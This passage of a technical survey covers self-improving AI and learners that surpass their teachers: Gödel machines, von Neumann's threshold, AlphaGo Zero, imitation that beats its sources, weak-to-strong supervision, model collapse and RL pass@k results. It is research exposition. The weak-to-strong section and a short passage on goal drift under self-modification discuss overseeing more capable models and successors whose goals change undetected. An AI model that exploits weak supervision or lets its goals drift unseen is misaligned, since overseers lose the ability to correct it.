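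The obstacle applies to a Gödel machine whenever its proof depends on the soundness of rewrites that its successor will later accept. The machine might avoid the obstacle for simple changes, for example by proving that a new multiplication routine gives the same answers as the old one in less time. The obstacle is much harder to avoid when the successor will generate changes that the present machine has never examined.

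Some critics thought this exaggerated the problem. One suggested requiring a proof of safety for every proposed change, and accepting that the machine would miss some changes that were safe but not provably so. *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a post from that discussion, replies that the research began from this "obvious" strategy. The trouble is that the rule excludes a whole class of successors, those that reason in the same way as the parent, which are the ones the parent would most like to build.

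Later work mostly weakens what the parent has to prove. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign almost exactly correct probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which avoids some of the paradoxes that arise when a system must be certain about itself. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method by which a system gradually assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own later judgements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. A parent can check by simulation that a successor behaves well for a million steps, but this doesn't guarantee that it will behave well on the next one.

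### Von Neumann's threshold

The intuition that a maker must exceed its product also troubled von Neumann, but he found a way for a machine to make an equally complex one without understanding it. His 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* first presents the argument that an automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as machinery to carry out the description. The maker would then always be more complicated than its product. Yet organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

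He imagined machines floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of a dozen or so kinds of part. The design has four components.

- A constructor, A, builds whatever machine its instructions describe.
- A copier, B, duplicates any set of instructions.
- A controller, C, has A build the machine, has B copy the instructions, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
- The instructions describe A, B and C together.

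B copies the instructions, so they don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an infinite regress. A interprets the same instructions that B copies without regard to their meaning. Biologists later found that cells treat DNA in a similar way.

The same design can build something more complicated than itself if it is given longer instructions. Von Neumann didn't find this mysterious, because the instructions already contain the added complexity. Something still has to supply those instructions, however. If they also describe an extra device, F, the machine builds F as well as a copy of itself, and a random change to the description of F passes to its descendants. Most random changes elsewhere are lethal. Von Neumann's construction therefore allows more complex descendants, but mutation and selection have to find them. It doesn't conflict with the bounds in "What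 information theory rules out" because the random changes come from outside the program.

From this, von Neumann generalized that "complication" is probably degenerative below a certain minimum level, so that automata there can make only simpler ones. Above that level, he thought, they can reproduce themselves or even make more complicated ones. In lectures that Arthur Burks edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he described complication as "the potentiality to do things" and thought the process could become explosive above the minimum level.

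The construction supports only the second half of the claim. It shows that one kind of machine can reproduce and have more complex descendants, but not that every simpler machine must produce something simpler still. Self-reproduction alone is also a poor sign that a machine has passed the threshold. In the 1980s Christopher Langton and John Byl designed much simpler loops that copy themselves in a computer simulation, but they did so by leaving out the universal constructor, so the loops can't build arbitrary machines.

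Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in 2000 that, for this reason, many readers had misunderstood von Neumann's purpose. He thought von Neumann's main achievement was showing how complexity could grow. Machines with a universal constructor and separate instructions form a vast network, in which small changes to the instructions lead from simple machines to ones of any complexity. But a real population might not follow such a path, especially if most changes are lethal.

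Engineers at the University of Michigan, including Pierre Kabamba and Galip Ulsoy, tried to make the threshold exact. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* introduces a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases it falls irreversibly from parent to descendant. An entity can avoid this decline only if its rank reaches a threshold. The paper then uses this result to derive the least information needed to specify such an entity and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

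A simplified version of the idea shows how a finite threshold can arise. A machine that can't make any other has rank 0, one that can make only machines of rank 0 has rank 1, and so on. Suppose there are only ten kinds of machine. In a line of eleven, each made by the one before, at least one kind must appear twice. The steps between its two appearances can be repeated forever, so any machine that can start a line of eleven can start an endless one.

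In *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, Menezes and Kabamba (2008) wanted to use work of this kind to reduce the mass of equipment that a spacecraft must carry to start a colony of self-reproducing robots. They asked which robots and resources should make up the initial "seed". The work makes part of von Neumann's claim precise, but it measures the ability to have descendants that can reproduce, so an unintelligent robot could meet the threshold and produce equally unintelligent copies of itself for ever.

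### A threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it is capable of introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operations and use the results to decide what to change. Their starting point is a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*):

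$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here φ_e stands for what program *e* does. For example, if *f* turns a program into one that prints the original, then some program prints its own code. Such a program, called a quine, works like von Neumann's machine in that it contains a description of most of itself and uses that description both as instructions and as text to copy.

Zhang and colleagues choose an *f* that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that some program does this to its own code.

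Their completeness theorem shows that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a series of self-modifications, and rewrite any part of itself along the way. In the proof, the program counts through all possible texts until it has stored the target, and then outputs it. The evaluator accepts every change, so, as with Ashby's air molecules, nothing picks out the useful results. The proof also assumes a particular rule for making changes. A program whose stored rule is to leave everything as it is will never reach any other program, so the theorem shows only what the design allows under a suitable choice of rules.

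A second theorem shows that if a finite system can work out and carry out any chosen edit to itself without an outside copy of its code, it must contain a description from which it can reconstruct itself, and the machinery to do so. One such edit changes nothing, and making it means reproducing the entire code. The system can't store that code as a literal copy inside itself, because the copy would be as long as the whole.

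A third theorem applies Rice's theorem, a classical result in computing, to show that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it meets a given standard of performance. A machine therefore has no general method for judging every possible successor correctly, but it can still recognise particular improvements. One can often prove that a specific program is faster, and can always run a program for a fixed number of steps.

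Zhang and colleagues also show that if the evaluator accepts only proofs like Schmidhuber's, and the part that proposes changes searches for such proofs, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Every change it makes is then guaranteed to be optimal, but changes it can prove optimal are hard to find.

The paper calls it a conjecture that language models need introspection to keep improving, and admits that even a system above the threshold may not get better. The argument applies to language models by analogy, because a language model is a large set of weights with no short symbolic description of itself. The paper surveys evidence that current models know something about themselves, and the results are mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage. The paper concludes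 that models have only "quasi-introspection", and suggests that this may be why many attempts at self-improvement soon level off. An unreliable evaluator would explain the levelling off just as well.

The theorem about self-description doesn't apply if the environment gives a system its own code, or if the changes are blind. A program that can open its own source files falls under the first exception, as does a model that can access the disk where its weights are stored. Evolution falls under the second. Natural selection made people out of organisms that had no model of themselves, although Zhang and colleagues describe blind change as degenerative. AI laboratories have also repeatedly trained better networks without having a complete working model of them. The conjecture could still be true of systems that improve entirely on their own, but these cases show that improvement in general doesn't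 require the maker to understand what it is changing.

### Proof and testing as grounds for a change

All these limits apply to improvement guaranteed in advance. In Alexander's result, the child can score as high as its parent only if the parent gives up knowing that the child is truthful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents get stuck because they act only on proof, and Rice's theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. A maker that accepts a successor because it did well in a test avoids all these limits, but it will sometimes be wrong.

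Suppose the old version of a program solves 500 of 1,000 new problems and the revised version solves 560 of another 1,000. If the two were equally good, a gain at least this large would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand. The result is good evidence of improvement on problems of this kind, but it proves nothing about other kinds. Nobody has to understand why the revised version is better to run this test. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical or experimental tests.

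Even quite unreliable tests can lead to large improvements. Suppose that 60% of the changes a machine accepts make it 1% better and the other 40% make it 1% worse. After a thousand changes, its ability has grown by a factor of

$$1.01^{600} \times 0.99^{400} \approx 7,$$

although no single change came with a guarantee. This assumes that the gains don't get smaller as the machine improves, which is an empirical question that logic can't settle.

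The case for proof is stronger when one bad change can do lasting harm. If each change has a 1% chance of altering the machine's goals in a way no test detects, the chance that a hundred changes leave them intact is about 37%. A later gain in ability can make up for an earlier loss of ability, but it won't restore a lost goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to keep the same goals from one generation to the next, so they had a better reason to insist on proof than someone who only wants more capable successors.

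## Learning systems that surpass their teachers

Machine learning has produced many systems that do a task better than the source they learned from, and usually nobody could prove beforehand that they would. Samuel's checkers program was an early example. Where the improvement comes from matters because extra computation, for example, can keep improving a learner after it has absorbed everything its teachers know.

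### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, had no human player as a teacher. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

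Before each move, the program searches. It explores 1,600 lines of play from the current position, and at each step of a line it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}.$$

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the search has tried the move, *N*_all is how many times it has tried all the moves in total, and *c* is a fixed number. The second term favours moves the network rates as likely, but it shrinks as the search tries them again.

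Suppose that only two moves are worth considering. The network gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%, but the positions that follow average 0.4 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If *c* is 1, the search tries the first move about 100 times and the second about 1,500 times. The program then trains the network on the results of the search, by lowering

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

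where *v* is the network's estimate of the result, *z* is the actual result of the game, *p* is the network's probability for each move and π is the share of tries that the search gave it. (A further term keeps the weights small.) In the example, training pushes the probability of the second move from 20% towards 94%. The next search then starts from a better network and usually finds better moves again.

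In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher is the network with search, and the pupil is the same network without it. The pupil only has to get closer to its teacher's level, not surpass it, because adding search to the improved pupil makes a stronger teacher. Samuel's checkers program also learned from its own lookahead, but AlphaGo Zero learned from who won each game as well.

DeepMind also had the program test each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and replace that version only if the new one won more than 55% of the games. A new version that was only as good as the best one would pass by luck about 2% of the time. The test was not essential, since a later program, AlphaZero, learned without it.

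### What search and people contributed

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The score was 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

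| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days), with search | Its own games | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then its own | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then its own | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then its own | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | Its own games | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which had used search on 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. Training had therefore moved much of the benefit of search into the network's weights. Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the finished network, which, taken literally, means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

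For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. Imitation helped it improve faster at first but limited how well it could play, and AlphaGo Zero outplayed it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered common human corner sequences and eventually preferred variants that people had not known.

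DeepMind's researchers still contributed a great deal. They gave the program the rules, which let it simulate any line of play perfectly and score a finished game without error. They also wrote the search and training procedures, designed the network to suit the board's grid, and made use of the board's symmetry. Two of their design choices, a newer type of network and the merging of two networks into one, each added around 600 Elo points in tests on the same set of games. The program discovered none of this itself, and its learning procedure did not change during the 40 days in which its play improved.

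AlphaZero extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against a leading program in each game. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined about 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

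DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The same algorithm works across games of this kind, but each network gained only one skill, so a network that had mastered Go could not play chess. Most problems also lack exact rules like those of Go, which is the main difficulty in training language models to reason through self-play.

### A chess model that outplays the players it imitates

AlphaGo Zero improved by acting and seeing what happened. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a learner that only imitates people can sometimes surpass them too, which is surprising because it has no such results to learn from.

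Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million weights to continue the written record of chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the models neither the board nor the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three low strength levels. The models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, well above every player in their training data. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

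The effect appeared only when the models chose moves at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At temperature τ, a model with learned probabilities *p* picks move *a* with probability

$$\frac{p_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p_b^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose 40% of players in some position find the good move, 30% make one mistake, and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator also finds the good move 40% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, practically always.

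Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, assuming that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. The imitator's expected performance is then the average of its teachers', which can't exceed that of the best one. Lowering the temperature works something like a vote, because the imitator more often chooses the moves that are most common among its teachers.

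The vote mattered most in a few positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

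### Why a vote can beat the voters

Suppose that three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648.$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right about 75% of the time. This gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If shared misconceptions lead them all to go wrong on the same 40% of questions, a thousand judges do no better than one. Voting can also do harm, because it amplifies whatever most judges believe. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right even less often.

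| Number of judges | Each right 60%, independent mistakes | Each right 60%, identical mistakes | Each right 40%, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 2% |

This may explain why the chess model with the highest cap failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Most players rated 1500 make the same mistakes as each other. In positions common enough to measure, the players' choices became less varied as the cap rose. But with only three caps to compare, the evidence for this explanation is suggestive at most.

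The gain was in a single skill. A vote can find the best move only among those that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different experts know

A model can also benefit from teachers who know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can outperform every teacher it imitates. In *skill denoising*, the teachers' random errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question as the teachers who know that subject would. In *skill generalization*, the model combines what several teachers know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

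To test these separately, Abreu and colleagues created a fictional world by taking a network of facts from Wikidata and replacing the people, places and organisations with invented ones, so that no language model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences that stated facts.

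In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. The model was right more than 80% of the time at a temperature of zero, but only about as often as a single expert at a temperature of 1. The true answer can be the most common one even though only about 20 of the 100 experts give it, because the other 80 are spread across many possible wrong answers.

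Selection doesn't require independent errors. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, while for a cryptographer the figures are the other way round. Each is right 60% of the time over both subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text on law is right

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

of the time, and likewise on cryptography. It beats both experts even at a temperature of 1. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply, because the experts are no longer equally likely to write on every subject. If they were, the model would be back at 60%. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

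Generalization proved harder. The model had to complete sentences that combined two facts, such as one about the city where a woman's employer is based, when one expert knew who employed her and another knew where that employer had its head office. It had trained on 80,000 two-step facts, each known to a single expert. On those that no single expert knew, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. It knew nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty was combining them. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem into one of selection, since some expert knows each step.

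The model in these experiments only had to recall facts. Outside them, selection is probably a large part of why a chatbot can answer questions on more subjects than any one person can. That is a gain in general capability over an individual, but not over everybody who wrote the training text. Good's argument ran into trouble because it treated one person and a community as the same thing. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would learn to do something that its sources could not do even together.

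### Weak supervisors and strong students

In a third kind of experiment, the learner is a more capable system than its teacher from the start. OpenAI wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. The fraction of the gap that the student closed is the *performance gap recovered*:

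$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or one half. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Students recovered only about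 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

Pre-training had already given the student most of the ability it needed to surpass its supervisor, and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do. Burns and colleagues expected this, and several of their results support it. The largest models could do many of the tasks about as well from five examples as after full training. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors too.

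People, not the weak model, produced the more intelligent system when they pre-trained the larger model. The weak model then brought out one skill at a time. The result matters more for control, because it suggests a less capable supervisor can get useful work out of a more capable system. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make this look too easy. The student models had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included questions like those in the tests, whereas nobody can write superhuman answers to train a future model on. A future model may also be much better at predicting human mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting those of a small model, and might reproduce them.

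### What later work added

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge can explain how a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. If the two make independent mistakes, at least one of them is right on 88% of questions, so the student could surpass the teacher by keeping what it knew and adding some of what the teacher knew. If the teacher already knows everything the student knows, combining their knowledge can't take the student past the teacher. This is similar to the point about voting, with the student as one of the voters.

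According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and the damage from confidently wrong labels grows sharply when the test questions differ from the training questions. The paper adds a verifier that uses the network's internal activity to estimate which labels are reliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three-step procedure and measure as Burns and colleagues.

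Theory has since supported the view that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has, at least for simple networks. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student whose pre-training has narrowed down where a useful pattern lies without identifying it. If the pattern has been narrowed down to *s* of the input's *d* dimensions, the number of weakly labelled examples the student needs grows roughly as *s*^1.5 and does not depend on *d*, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 dimensions narrowed down to 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples.

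The error bound in their theorem is never lower than the teacher's own error, so it does not guarantee that the student will find the pattern more accurately than its teacher. The student's advantage is that it keeps its other skills, which the specialised teacher never had. Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary training on correct answers can erase some of those skills. However, the two students in that comparison differ in their training inputs as well as in the answers they learn from. The weakly supervised student practises on inputs from its own area of knowledge, while the other practises on inputs of every kind.

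This leaves open whether a student with no head start can surpass its teacher by imitation alone. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations assumed the student had more capacity than the teacher, had stronger limits on the size of its weights, or stopped training early. It studies the case where none of these holds, starting with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

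A small example shows how such a student could surpass its teacher. Suppose a teacher predicts house prices by giving the correct weight to floor area, but also a mistaken weight to the colour of the front door. The student sees a few of the teacher's predictions, all for houses with the same neutral door colour. It chooses the smallest weights that fit them, so it copies the weight for floor area and leaves the weight for door colour at zero. The student is now more accurate than its teacher on houses in general, though it learned only from the teacher's predictions. This result depended on luck, because if the houses had varied in door colour and not in floor area, the student would have copied the mistaken weight and missed the correct one. Later students trained in the same way can't keep improving either, because each round can only drop some of the original teacher's weights, and once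 the mistaken ones are gone, only correct ones are left to drop.

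## Models trained on their own output

A model trained only on its own output has a teacher with exactly the same knowledge, so any improvement must come from extra computation or from some check on the output. Researchers have tried such training with no check, with the model judging its own output, and with a program that marks the answers.

### Training with no check

In the simplest experiment, researchers have a model write a body of text, train a second model on that text alone, have the second write text for a third, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models in such a series degenerate, an effect researchers call model collapse. Chen, Wang and Qu, whose July 2026 survey covers 1,250 papers on self-improvement, write that the later models lose the tails, or rare parts, of the original distribution.

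This can happen by chance alone. Suppose that one in 1,000 texts mentions a rare disease, and that each model exactly reproduces the frequency in its training data and writes 1,000 texts for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's texts mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn that it exists. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84%. In the remaining cases, it is about six times as common on average as it was at the start. The process therefore isn't biased against rare topics, but they tend to disappear because their loss is permanent.

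*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies the same process in two tiny models, one that estimates the bias of a coin and one that fits a bell curve, each from 100 samples per generation. If the coin model draws 100 heads in one generation, its estimated probability of heads becomes 100%, so every later generation also draws only heads.

Later researchers found a simple remedy. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes it as keeping some of the original human data and adding the generated data to it. If each generation in the example trains on the original 1,000 texts and 1,000 new ones, at least one of its 2,000 texts will mention the disease. The mixture model in "What information theory rules out" behaves similarly because a steady share of outside data keeps pulling the system back.

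In a 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu still called collapse the field's most contested empirical question. Some theorists treat it as a general law of closed loops, while others treat it as an engineering problem and point to image generators that can train on their own pictures if developers control how errors build up. The survey argues that purely closed loops do degrade, that no practical system has to be one, and that nobody has worked out how little outside information is enough. Even the remedy only prevents damage and does not itself make the successor better than the model it learns from.

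### When a model marks its own work

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. If a language model is also better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap, it could improve by training only on the answers it produces and then rates as good.

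Suppose a model approves a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Training on the approved answers then changes the odds that an answer is right by a factor of *a*/*b*:

$$\text{odds after} = \frac{a}{b} \times \text{odds before}.$$

A model that is right 30% of the time has odds of 3 to 7 of being right. If it approves 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the odds double every round, and its accuracy rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. But if it approves 80% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 28% after one round and keeps falling. Both calculations assume that these approval rates stay the same as the model's answers change.

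Models working from their own output seem to improve in some cases and to repeat themselves or reinforce their mistakes in others. Self-Verified Distillation, one method in the survey, starts with questions that have no stored answers and filters a model's solutions by asking the model to verify them. It improves the model's results in mathematics, science and coding. But Tan and colleagues found that when the reward depends on the model's confidence, training reinforces the mistakes the model is most confident about. In another study, the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to increase the amount of new information again.

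### Sharpening

A model can also improve without judging its answers. Suppose it answers a question correctly 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 14 wrong answers, so that each of these comes up 5% of the time. If it answers the question 50 times, the right answer will be the most common one in more than 99% of cases. The model can then train on the most common answer and learn to give it on the first try. As in AlphaGo Zero, training stores the result of a longer computation in the weights.

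The survey *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) summarises what Huang and colleagues call sharpening as moving a model toward outputs to which it already assigned high probability. Sharpening may explain some otherwise puzzling results. In one case in the survey, a model got better at programming after training on its own samples, without a verifier or teacher. The researchers had only adjusted the temperature and cut off the least probable tokens when drawing the samples.

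The example also shows why sharpening stops helping. After one round, the model's first answer nearly always matches the winner of its vote, so a second round adds little. Voting also can't produce an answer that the model never gives, and it makes results worse where the most common answer is wrong.

### Pass@k and the case that training only sharpens

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers brings in outside information because a verifier scores each answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

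They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@*k* is easier to satisfy than a vote, because one correct answer is enough, however many others are wrong. It is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model is, but a better guide to what it can do at all.

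Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Average pass@*k* before training | Average pass@*k* after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern when they compared open models before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version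 when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one solution used sound reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every *k* they tried.

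A common training method partly explains the result. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0. Training then strengthens or weakens attempt *i* in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward and σ_r its standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if all eight attempts fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a success in fewer than 1% of such groups. The method therefore has least effect on just those problems where a success would be new.

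### Whether longer or better training adds abilities

One reply is that the training runs Yue and colleagues studied were too short. The ProRL project trained for much longer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported that the range of problems its model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others.

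Another reply is that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that if a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's output less varied and so lower its chances of solving other problems. Some problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

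Jinkun Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. They penalised failed attempts directly, so a group of eight failures still changed the weights. On three of four benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems. The experiment is strong evidence that the narrowing is avoidable, but much weaker evidence that the range of solvable problems grows.

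The kind of task may matter too. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of paragraphs. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained model solved five of 100 such questions that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model solved. The counts were the same for questions that needed two independent searches.

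These are small numbers. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Across both kinds of question, the model gained ten and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. A copy of the model that instead learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved four fewer of the sequential questions than the base model.

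The largest gains come from extra outside help. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the student could solve, trained the student on those solutions, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward failed to teach a behaviour that a small model showed about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding partial progress, which requires someone to know what such progress looks like, raised that rate to nearly 50%.

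### The results of late 2026

Most of the newest evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares 20 trained models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang splits each gain into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong on all eight attempts.

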